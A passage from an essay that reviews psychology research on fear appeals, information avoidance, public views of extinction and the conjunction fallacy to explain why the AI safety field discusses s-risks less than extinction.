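Health researchers have tested frightening messages for decades. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. A typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the people who hadn't. The messages worked better if they also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. However, an earlier review, Witte and Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), found that very frightening messages that offered little help produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger.

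Warnings about s-risks are an extreme case of a frightening message that offers little help. People who see an anti-smoking advertisement can stop smoking, but readers of an essay about conflict between superintelligent AIs have no step as simple to take. Two of the rival explanations could therefore reinforce each other, because a shortage of useful projects leaves readers with no way to act on their fear, and readers who turn away from the topic do not start new projects.

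People sometimes pay to avoid bad news. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) offered people a herpes test and let them pay to avoid it. Participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type of the virus. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey followed people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure. Few took the genetic test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their health, and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease.

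The Huntington's study is a worrying parallel because avoidance was associated with estimates that were too low. But its participants were avoiding news about their own bodies, whereas AI researchers who read about s-risks mostly learn about the possible suffering of others, often in the distant future. Reading about disasters is also part of these researchers' job. The results probably apply better to students deciding whether to enter the field than to people who have been in it for ten years.

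Fear of death does not explain the public's reactions to AI very well either. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers partly blame a tendency to avoid reminders of death, but the psychological research behind that explanation is in some doubt. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes how 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce one of its best-known effects. And in focus groups, the worries about children often concerned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, so that topic also reminds people of death.

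The researchers' other suggestion, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits these results better. If it is right, the public will care little about simulated minds in another galaxy, however openly people discuss them. Nobody seems to have included a message about s-risks in a test like this one, although adding one would be inexpensive.

### Is a focus on extinction natural?

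The field's priorities would need no further explanation if people naturally thought of extinction as the worst thing that could happen. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with 2,507 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

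Philosophers who care about the long-term future usually choose the second, because only extinction rules out all later generations. Most participants chose the first. They thought extinction was bad and that people should prevent it, but were mainly concerned with the immediate deaths and suffering. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or described a version in which everyone became sterile and nobody was killed. Most saw it that way when survival would have led to a wonderful future.

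The special weight the field gives to extinction goes beyond common sense, because it depends on caring a great deal about future generations and expecting their lives to be good. This favours the moral-views explanation, since researchers with those views would put extinction first even if no norm discouraged them from discussing s-risks. Most of the field's members have already thought about the long term, so they would probably answer more like the participants who received the extra prompts.

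The study had no questions about outcomes worse than extinction, so it doesn't show how the public would rank s-risks. If people focus on immediate suffering, they might take a future full of misery very seriously, or they might ignore it because the victims are distant and don't exist yet.

Drescher's post illustrates how far values can drive priorities. Drescher puts the chance of an s-risk at somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, which many people who work on extinction could accept. But Drescher would want about ten years of extreme bliss to make up for one second of extreme suffering, a ratio of roughly 300 million to one. Someone who shared the forecast but weighed bliss and suffering equally could reasonably put extinction first, and censorship would not be needed to explain the disagreement.

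### Vivid scenarios can inflate estimates

Discussion can also distort people's judgment by making s-risks seem more likely than they are. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. But the average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

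This result should apply to AI researchers better than the health studies do, since the participants were experts forecasting politics and war. The story about Poland has the same structure as one in which two AIs come into conflict, one threatens the other's simulated citizens, and it then carries out the threat. Each added detail makes the story easier to believe but the full sequence of events less likely. People who read such stories every week may come to overestimate the danger, and so may anyone who relies on their judgment.

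Trying to imagine a scenario that is hard to picture can instead make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Those who read about familiar symptoms such as headaches then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague ones such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. Billions of suffering software workers are harder to imagine than torture by a dictator, so readers may underestimate that danger even after a long and careful explanation.

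The 2019 guidelines were right that graphic descriptions can make bad outcomes seem likelier than they are, and asking writers to avoid them may have made some readers' estimates more accurate. But that doesn't justify keeping the scenarios themselves private, because readers need to see a scenario to judge how likely it is. They can correct for a persuasive story by writing down a probability for each step. If a scenario requires five steps with a 60% chance each, its overall probability is less than 8%.
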